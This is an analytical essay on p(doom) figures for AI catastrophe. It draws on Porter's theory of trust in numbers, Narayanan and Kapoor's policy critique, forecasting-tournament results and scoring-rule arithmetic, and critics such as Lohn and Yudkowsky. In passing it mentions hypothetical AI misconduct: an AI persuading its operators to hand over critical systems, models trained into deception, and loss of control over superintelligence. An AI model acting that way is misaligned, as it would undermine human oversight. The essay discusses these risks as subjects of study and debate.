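# Porter's "Trust in Numbers" and p(doom) estimates of AI catastrophe

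## Porter's account of why people trust numbers, and what p(doom) is

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers, company heads and journalists share these figures, which range from practically zero to above 99%. People disagree about what the figures are good for. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on them.

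A historian might also ask why anyone would state a fear of this kind as a percentage, and why others would take notice. The historian of science Theodore Porter has a well-known general answer to why modern societies rely so heavily on numbers. *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued with a new preface in 2020) argues that groups turn to figures and fixed rules when outsiders do not trust their judgment. Porter's cases are insurance offices, accountants and dams. Extending the thesis to AI forecasts is a new argument, and anyone who makes it needs to know fairly exactly what Porter claims.

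### Numbers as an answer to distrust

In Florin and Porter's *The Greatest Number*, an interview that grew out of conversations begun in 2017, Porter says that accountants, bookkeepers and economists developed their methods to solve their own problems. They wanted the dignity of science but did not take their techniques from it. This differs from the usual account, in which measurement and mathematics succeeded in astronomy and physics and were then copied by governments, businesses and social scientists.

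Some of the best evidence for this is the order in which fields adopted significance tests, which are used to judge whether a pattern in data might be due to chance. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, points out that social and biological researchers adopted these tests before physicists did. In psychology the tests came in through school testing and through parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claims. Parapsychologists faced so much suspicion that they needed any sign of objectivity they could get. Porter grants that social scientists wanted to resemble physicists, but thinks they wanted just as much to resemble accountants. An old edition of the American psychologists' publication manual instructed authors to treat a significance test like an income tax return, taking what was due and no more.

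Porter uses "objective" to mean that a result does not depend on who does the measuring, so any two experts would reach the same result, leaving aside whether it is true. Mechanical objectivity is Porter's term for achieving this through explicit public rules that leave little room for personal judgment. On a UCLA faculty page, Porter describes it as using rules "to confine and tame the personal and subjective". The alternative is expert judgment, where people accept a conclusion because of the training and standing of whoever reached it, without a rule that others could apply. Medicine uses both. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) notes that doctors kept their personal judgment in diagnosis, while regulators managed to impose objective measures on drug testing.

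Porter also calls quantification a "technology of distance". People who work closely together can settle a question through skill, unspoken understandings and knowledge of who is reliable. These are of little use to a legislator or an investor who will never meet them, but such outsiders can use a number produced by known rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts this use of numbers with high-energy physics, where the leading researchers rely more on finely graded assessments of one another than on the standard routines of objectivity.

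So rules should matter most in fields that Porter describes as "weaker, less prestigious, contested, or politically exposed". "Weak community" is shorthand for such a profession or discipline. It is weak because outsiders will not defer to it, whether or not its members are competent. Wise, Morgan and colleagues, in *Ted's Numbers*, a volume of tributes to Porter, call the idea "thoroughly counterintuitive", since most people assume that a bureaucracy full of figures is strong.

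### The Army Corps of Engineers

The Army Corps of Engineers, the branch of the US Army that builds dams and river works, best illustrates the mechanism. The book's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that officials early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone, so it had little reason to standardise how it produced them. The Corps did already use some quantification. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) describes how Congress told the Corps in 1927 to study every major river basin in the country, and how the resulting reports used rough tallies of benefits and costs to discipline a growing programme.

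In the Flood Control Act of 1936, the U.S. Congress declared that the federal government should take part in flood-control works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. From then on, the Corps had to find a benefit-cost ratio above one before a project could go ahead. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps were mostly eager to win projects for their own districts, and Porter, in a line that the National Academies quote, placed the act among the legislature's heroic efforts "to control its own bad habits".

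A ratio like this is easy to dispute. A hypothetical dam that costs $10 million and brings $12 million in benefits passes with a ratio of 1.2, but if an opponent can discredit a quarter of the benefits, the ratio falls to 0.9 and the dam fails. Electricity companies had reason to challenge the Corps's figures because they saw power from public dams as government interference in private business. They argued that the Corps had exaggerated its benefits by neglecting how electricity use varies over the day. Railway companies, which stood to lose freight to the canals, said that sheltered bureaucrats did not understand what shippers needed. Both sent people to congressional hearings, which had until then been cosy, and made the Corps explain its sampling, freight forecasts, estimates of savings over other transport and assumed interest rates. According to Porter, they won few of these disputes,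 but their questioning made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

Rival agencies did more damage. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Department of the Interior, built irrigation dams in the dry western states, and its territory overlapped with the Corps's. Both agencies wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on the balance of irrigation and flood-control benefits. But each agency measured benefits in its own way, and the two methods gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. By 1940, in Porter's account, the process was completely out of control, and open political fighting went on for more than a decade.

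A good deal of money depended on the classification. Federal reclamation law put conditions on landowners with more than 160 acres of project land, and large owners on the Kings River later argued that a flood-control dam was exempt from the law. Congress gave the dam, Pine Flat, to the Corps in 1944. One reason the court gave for this decision in *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Company*, a later suit about the project, was that studies had found greater benefits from flood control. The court also observed that the legislative record contained so many statements that every party could find one to cite. Even then, the Bureau held that irrigators should repay $14.2 million of the cost, while the Corps expected $12 million from them and the State of California estimated $10 million.

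The agencies first tried to end such feuds by negotiating a common method. When that failed, they tried to base one on economic theory and brought in academic economists, under scrutiny from the federal Bureau of the Budget and later the courts. Engineers had therefore been practising cost-benefit analysis for some time before economists took it up, as Porter (2007) also notes in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*. Livingstone, in *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, quotes the book's conclusion that the method became a universal standard through "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust", and that the megalomania of experts had little to do with it. Uniform rules took away some of the agencies' autonomy, but the numbers remained political and, as Surfing Complexity stresses, negotiable.

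The Corps had friends in Congress and usually got the dams it wanted. It was weak only in that it could not refuse when strong opponents demanded to see its calculations.

### Professions that lost their discretion, and one that kept it

American accountants had less protection. In the 1920s and 1930s some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public should rely on professional judgment instead. They largely lost the argument, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, from dictating everything to it. Porter notes that, as a result, shareholders receive audited accounts in standard categories but generally no opinion from the auditor on whether the firm is sound, even though legal accounts can mislead.

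British actuaries, the mathematicians of life insurance, had made much the same argument to Parliament in the nineteenth century and won. Insurance companies had been collecting premiums and then failing, and a parliamentary committee wanted an objective procedure for telling sound firms from unsound ones. Experienced actuaries testified that no such procedure could exist, and warned that state rules of calculation might only produce "uniform errors". Charles Ansell had argued similarly before another select committee a decade earlier. He feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant young mathematician straight from university with no experience of the business. Hagendijk, in a review of the book and its reception, confirms that the actuaries succeeded and the accountants failed. He adds a second secure group, French state engineers, who withstood similar pressure as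 an elite built into a centralised state.

The British actuaries and American accountants made nearly the same argument about nearly the same kind of work, so they should have fared alike if the subject matter decided how far rules replace judgment. But Porter thinks American political culture was more democratic and less trusting than Europe's, and a few cases in different countries cannot cleanly separate the effect of a profession's standing from that of the politics around it. The British outcome was also not obviously better. The actuaries also argued that too much openness would alarm the public, and Ravetz blames the same closed style of regulation for much of the "mad cow" epidemic in British cattle.

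### Four marks of the thesis

Four features recur where a weak community gives way to numbers, and together they make a test for other cases:

1. Outsiders with some power distrust the group and press it to justify its conclusions.
2. The group works by public rules, and different people who follow those rules arrive at the same number.
3. Experts give up discretion that they would rather have kept.
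4. Disputes between rival figures lead to a standard method.

Outside pressure is not enough for Porter's account to apply, since actuaries faced it and kept their discretion. The use of numbers is not enough either. Porter says that accountants would use figures even without distrust, because they deal with money. Distrust explains why they ended up with almost nothing else to offer.

Porter's thesis is about why people trust numbers, so it cannot show whether the numbers are true. People may accept a benefit-cost ratio because it follows the rules, even though it is badly wrong, and an estimate that nobody trusts may be right. Porter ends the 1996 article by denying that modern methods of quantification are "evil or false". Tracing p(doom) to distrust would therefore not show whether 1%, 20% or 90% is the best estimate.

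### What p(doom) means

The probability in p(doom) is subjective, meaning it expresses how strongly someone believes a claim. An actuary who says that one in a hundred people of a certain age will die within the year is instead reporting a frequency, counted in a reference class, which is the set of past cases used to estimate a new one. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* illustrates the difference with a figure of 20%, which does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of such cases. A person who gives that figure means something closer to the odds at which they would consider a bet fair, here four to one against, ignoring the difficulty of collecting winnings after a catastrophe.

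The rules of probability require a person's subjective probabilities to be consistent with each other. Someone who puts doom at 20% has to put its absence at 80%, and cannot rate extinction by AI as more likely than extinction from any cause. But the rules don't determine the starting probabilities, so two people can follow all of them, look at the same evidence and still reach very different estimates.

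The term p(doom) probably first appeared in May 2009, in a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum whose members like to attach explicit probabilities to their beliefs. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested attention-seeking as one reason and gave as an example the 0.5 that the astronomer Martin Rees had mentioned in *Our Final Century*. He was writing about the end of the world in general and did not mention AI. LessWrong readers and AI researchers then used the term as shorthand for over a decade. It reached a wide public in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and two of the best-known AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of the technology's dangers.

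Bengio's estimate from July 2023 is an example of how people arrive at a p(doom). Bengio put the chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI would then be turned against humanity at scale, either by itself or by its human users, at more than 50%. The product is more than 25%, but Bengio also had other considerations in mind and said "around, like, 20 per cent".

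People also mean different things by "doom". In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of human extinction at only about 20%. Within a week *The Independent* reported the first figure in a headline as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. A month later Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI safety institute, said 50%, assuming someone builds artificial superintelligence.

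So Christiano's 50% and Irving's 50% are answers to different questions. A condition like Irving's can change a figure greatly. For example, someone who thought superintelligence had an even chance of arriving this century, and who accepted 50% if it did, would put p(doom) from superintelligence this century at 25%.

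## Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the probabilities in policy

Clearer definitions would remove some of the disagreement over p(doom), but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would remain even if everyone answered the same question. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can give a government a good enough reason to believe any particular figure. They object only to the use of forecasting in public policy. They have no objection to it as an academic activity, and they accept that companies may find it useful.

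A government that acts on a forecast imposes the consequences on everybody, whereas someone who reads odds on the Kentucky Derby can ignore them. The government therefore has to explain the forecast to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor base this requirement on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One policy they have in mind is restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. People and companies who benefit from these models would want to know why they should give them up. Porter, whom Narayanan and Kapoor do not mention, describes railway companies making a similar demand of the Army Corps of Engineers.

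### Past cases, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: point to past cases, derive the probability from a theory, or ask for trust in the forecaster's own judgment. They argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

Car insurers can rely on past cases, and their estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar. This choice of reference class matters more in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has used the example of Greece leaving the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have suggested reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps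 us judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. They concede that AI differs from the other cases only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

Scientists can estimate the likelihood of an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, even though nobody has ever recorded one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how much energy it would take to darken the skies with dust and ruin world agriculture. A sceptic can check each step. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event, whereas the unknowns with AI are future inventions and how people will govern them. Some researchers have estimated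 how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it will match the human brain. That assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether the AI could be controlled.

A reader who commented under the essay pointed out another difference between asteroids and AI. The chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes is a clear quantity, and a government can compare it with the chance after a deflection mission. AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. So even with a reliable p(doom) of 10%, a minister would not know how much a particular law would reduce it.

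That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a subjective probability only lets forecasters avoid explaining themselves, and that forecasters with neither relevant cases nor a theory are guessing. Their essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that a risk estimate should allow for the possibility that the assessment itself is wrong, and that this often matters most for unlikely events with very high stakes. But no model can calculate the probability that it is mistaken, so forecasters who follow Bostrom's advice have to add a guess to their model's estimate.

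### What forecasters said in 2022, and since

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts based on this kind of judgment in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Narayanan and Kapoor call the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

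The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and their 75th percentile was only 1%. Few participants changed their minds, although they had spent months trying to persuade each other. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found hardly any quantitative models. The reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might persuade its operators to hand over critical systems, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

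Such a wide spread matters when a government uses the figure in a cost-benefit calculation. In a world of eight billion people, a 12% risk of extinction amounts to 960 million expected deaths and a 0.25% risk to 20 million. Even the lower figure could seem to justify a great deal, which is part of what worries Narayanan and Kapoor. With so many lives at stake, even a made-up probability of 1% will seem to call for draconian measures such as stopping AI development. Some people also count everyone who would never be born, which makes the expected loss so large that almost any probability would seem to justify such measures. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

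XPT participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newer figures don't agree any better, partly because they answer different questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Attendees of the public event, at Harvard, averaged 50.5% on a similar question before it began, but they had chosen to come. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 5%. AI accounted for about three of the five percentage points.

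Forecasters give much higher figures for lesser harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Causing $100 billion in damages was enough to count as a major harm. The superforecasters' higher figure suggests that low estimates of extinction don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

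### Grading forecasters on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good forecasting record is a reason to trust estimates of extinction risk from AI. People often trust forecasters who can't explain their predictions because they have been right before, but extinction by AI is very unlike the questions on which forecasters have earned their records. Few people would believe someone who had called several elections correctly and then announced that aliens would land within a year. Tetlock, who helped to organise the XPT, raised a related concern with Karger and Atanasov some months before the tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they warned that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

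Narayanan and Kapoor also make a mathematical argument about scoring rules, which are formulas for grading probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave an event probability q receives ln(q) if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, and scores closer to zero are better. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

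Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F states it exactly. G never states a probability below 1%, and so would give a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they estimate that F would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better record than G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

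They derive these totals from G's floor, ε, which is 0.01 here. F and G differ only when the true probability is below ε, which happens on one question in a hundred. On those questions, F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is of the order of ε, so over all questions it is of the order of ε². Luck makes the scores vary far more than this, and averaging it out takes about 1/ε⁴ questions, or 100 million, ignoring constant factors. Under the Brier score, the overall advantage is only of the order of ε³, so it takes about 1/ε⁶ questions, or a trillion.

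But this calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so that luck affects their scores independently. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then make identical forecasts on 99 of every 100 questions, and luck on those questions would not affect the difference between their scores.

For the logarithmic score, the corrected calculation is short. Take a question whose true probability p is below ε. If the event happens, F does worse than G by ln(ε/p). If it does not, F does better by about ε − p. F's expected advantage on that question is therefore about

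p ln(p/ε) + ε − p.

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which the two forecasters tie, this comes to −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4. The variance comes almost entirely from the few unlikely events that do happen. It is approximately the average of p[ln(p/ε)]², which is also ε²/4. After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

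√N × ε/2 = 1.645, or N = (3.29/ε)².

With ε at 0.01, N is about 108,000, roughly a thousandth of the essay's figure. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score, so the enormous gap between the two rules also disappears.

Only about 1,000 of those 108,000 questions help to separate F from G, so a tournament that asked only about events with true probabilities below 1% would need roughly 1,000 questions. That number is approximate because only about five of the events would happen. Organisers would also have to guess which events were unlikely enough to include. Larger errors would show up with fewer questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events. If those forecasts are right, about three of the events should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. If the true probability of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen.

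So a tournament could detect overestimates of rare events, although it would have to be much larger than the XPT, which had 172 questions on all subjects. The objection about reference classes still applies, because even if a thousand questions showed who was good at forecasting dam failures and epidemics, a government would have to decide whether that skill carried over to superintelligent AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they argue that a forecaster with only a range in mind should report its higher end. They correct this in a footnote, which says that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of the range. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance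 that it is 10%. The mean is about 1%, a hundred times the value this person thinks most likely. Whether that counts as inflation is debatable, since this person should also bet as if the risk were 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect inflated figures because of who makes the forecasts. People often become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, and people who worry about existential risk may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They suggest that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety.

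### The first resolved questions

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the XPT's participants on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records, because a government could not choose between 3% and 0.38% by checking who had forecast better.

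Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that anyone who did trust the XPT figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because earlier research had found that experts forecast worse in their own fields. But in the XPT the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute looked at four measures of AI progress: scores on three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the observed outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

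Four related outcomes are a small sample, and someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating how dangerous it will be. But a forecaster whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow progress now has less reason to keep that estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor saw no clear reason why combining forecasts should improve accuracy, since most forecasters might share the same biases. In the follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median of all the forecasts on the resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, although it did not beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends. Taking the median removes errors that differ from person to person, but if everyone overestimates the risk of extinction for the same reason, the median will also be too high.

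### Forecasts that change with the evidence

Defenders of forecasting reply that a probability can be useful even when nobody can prove it right, because it changes with the evidence. Forecasters on Metaculus had no obvious reference class for a Russian invasion of Ukraine either. In mid-December 2021, they put the chance that Russia would invade before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Some commentators were still writing that month that Russia would not invade.

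Numbers can also help people find out where they disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts p(doom) at 0.01% and a colleague puts it at 10%. Both would be more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise p(doom) to 0.5% if it happened. The colleague gives it an 80% chance and would raise p(doom) only to 10.2%. They now know that they disagree about how likely this earlier event is, and they can watch for it.

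Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this. They support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where a good record counts for something as long as the outcome is clear. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought policymakers could learn very little from it. The war in Ukraine was also easier to forecast than extinction by AI, because the question's deadline was only a year away and people could watch troops gathering at the border.

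### Who has to prove what

If nobody can show that p(doom) is 10%, nobody can show that it is 0.01% either, so an unknown risk is not the same as a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader asked in a comment why the policies should not also be helpful if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They set those reasons aside because people who want to restrict freedom are relying on high estimates, and so have to justify them. Low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone proposed restrictions because of them.

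Governments do not always require proof of danger before restricting something. Drug regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, and few people consider this illegitimate. Someone who thinks advanced AI resembles a new drug will want its developers to show that it is safe too. A drug company can do this by running a trial, but it is hard to say what trial would show that an AI system could not lead to human extinction.

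The burden of proof also applies to only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. It may support their view that governments lack a justification for restricting AI development. But they also claim that such restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event and needs its own evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue their position more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They say that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also repeat their case against the probabilities and extend it to the rest of the cost-benefit calculation, arguing that nobody knows how large each policy's effects would be, or even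 whether they would be good or bad.

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which more observation is unlikely to resolve. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims that its makers did not intend, in the same category as YR4. They think the true risk may be zero, and that researchers may be able to find out whether it is. They therefore want governments to pay for that research and to collect better information on how AI is used and how it fails.

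Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, meaning that society should become better at absorbing harm, whatever its source. Much of this, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful on almost any view of AI. But they also favour wide access to AI, including open models, and admit that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely in the near future, so it depends on a judgment of probability that they do not state.

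By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished more finely between restrictions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They argue that it needs stronger justification when a government acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They think a licensing system for AI models would need much more justification.

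They have also said what could change their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the idea of AI as normal technology holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. Defenders of forecasting had asked sceptics for something like this, a development to watch for that would make them reconsider.

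## Other critics of a single risk figure, and the case for giving one

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government may act on p(doom), while other critics doubt that the number is much use to anyone. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% prompted some of the most recent criticism. Harford (2026) suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* that people make up a number because there are too many real considerations to keep in mind. Wright (2026) is at least as critical in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*.

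Critics often mix four objections together. They say that no observation could correct the number, that probability is a poor measure of ignorance, that a single figure hides the reasoning behind it, and that people multiply invented probabilities by enormous stakes. One can accept any of these objections and reject the rest. Some critics are also very worried about AI.

### Whether anything could correct the number

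The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the registers would have shown his mistake. An epidemiologist who put the fatality rate of COVID-19 at 10% in early 2020, when it was nearer 1%, would soon have seen the error in hospital data. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 30% can't be shown wrong in this way, because a good outcome is consistent with a 30% risk and nobody would be left to check the estimate if AI killed everyone.

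The Cosmos Institute uses an argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek to dispute a common defence of p(doom), that it only expresses a personal belief and so needs no reference class. According to this argument, the reference-class problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe affects every kind of probability, because even a degree of belief in a one-off event depends on what kind of event people take it to be.

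In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds can be calculated, from uncertainty, where people understand the situation too poorly to calculate them. Defenders of subjective probability reply that Knight's distinction disappears because a person can always state a degree of belief. The Cosmos Institute thinks this reply works only when the resulting number can be checked against events.

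No single outcome can refute a probability between 0 and 1, just as a dry day doesn't refute a 70% chance of rain. The Cosmos Institute accepts this, and trusts forecasters whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time. But it goes too far in claiming that no outcome could decide between a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50%. If both estimates had the same deadline and humanity survived it, that would be good evidence against the 95% estimate, because survival was ten times as likely under the other (50% against 5%).

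Survival would provide much less evidence about lower estimates. In the XPT, AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, which implies a 97% and a 99.62% chance of avoiding it. Reaching 2100 would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. So the objection is strongest for the kind of estimates that governments are most likely to hear from forecasting studies.

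The Cosmos Institute would rather researchers made claims that evidence could disprove, such as that a particular kind of training will make a model deceptive. It points out that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability of the next pandemic. They can fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap and reversible measures, and ask for visible results before spending more. The institute concedes that claims about deceptive models do not settle how to divide money between AI safety and pandemics.

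### Measuring ignorance separately

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants to keep the numbers but add to them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. There are three reasonable answers to questions about rolling a star:

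- You know that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might estimate the probability at 1/3.
- Only two sides are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

If you had seen every side, all three answers would be the same. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

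Lohn applies this to AI with three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C/(C + N).

Suppose two experts both give a p(doom) of 25%. The first has the numbers [0.25, 0.75, 0] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance, and 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. The second has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], and 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) is also 0.25. The first expert thinks the evidence mostly rules catastrophe out, and gives it a Plausibility of 25%. The second knows almost nothing either way, and gives it a Plausibility of 99.7%. A minister who heard only "25%" from both would think they agreed.

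The formula for probability ignores what we don't know, so people who use it are assuming that the unknown resembles the known. They could reasonably assume something else. If each unseen side of the die has an even chance of bearing a star, the probability of rolling one is 1/6 + 1/4, or about 42%. On the same assumption, the expert who knows almost nothing would give a p(doom) of about 50%. Lohn's main point still holds, because this is another way a single figure can conceal how little evidence there is.

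Combining experts' estimates causes more trouble. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and claim no ignorance. One standard rule for combining their estimates gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Another treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

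Lohn thinks policymakers should keep asking experts for probabilities, but should also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. Because so little is known about AI, Lohn expects that Plausibility could be alarmingly high and lead governments to act more aggressively.

### Numbers that hide the reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to predict that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, wishes that people would stop exchanging p(doom) figures. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces five complaints:

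1. The useful quantity is the probability of doom given some particular action.
2. People with the same number may have very different ideas of how AI works.
3. Forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort it.
4. Most people have no training in calibration, which means learning to give probabilities that match how often things happen.
5. In practice the number works as a "weird astrological sign", and this makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without social pressure.

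An example illustrates the first two complaints. Suppose Ann expects a 30% risk without an international treaty on AI and a 10% risk with one, and thinks a treaty is as likely as not. Ben expects a 20% risk either way. Both have a p(doom) of 20%, but only Ann has a reason to work on the treaty.

Yudkowsky held a similar view long before p(doom) became popular. In *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, from July 2008, he advised against turning gut feelings into probabilities and wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers". His example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him more than the collider did, so he seemed to put the collider's risk below one in a million. But he also doubted that he could make a million equally confident statements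 and be wrong only about once, which suggested a higher risk. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. He thought people should pick a number and revise it as soon as it clashed with their other numbers, because this is a good way to find mistakes. Yudkowsky's two incompatible estimates are a fair example of such a mistake.

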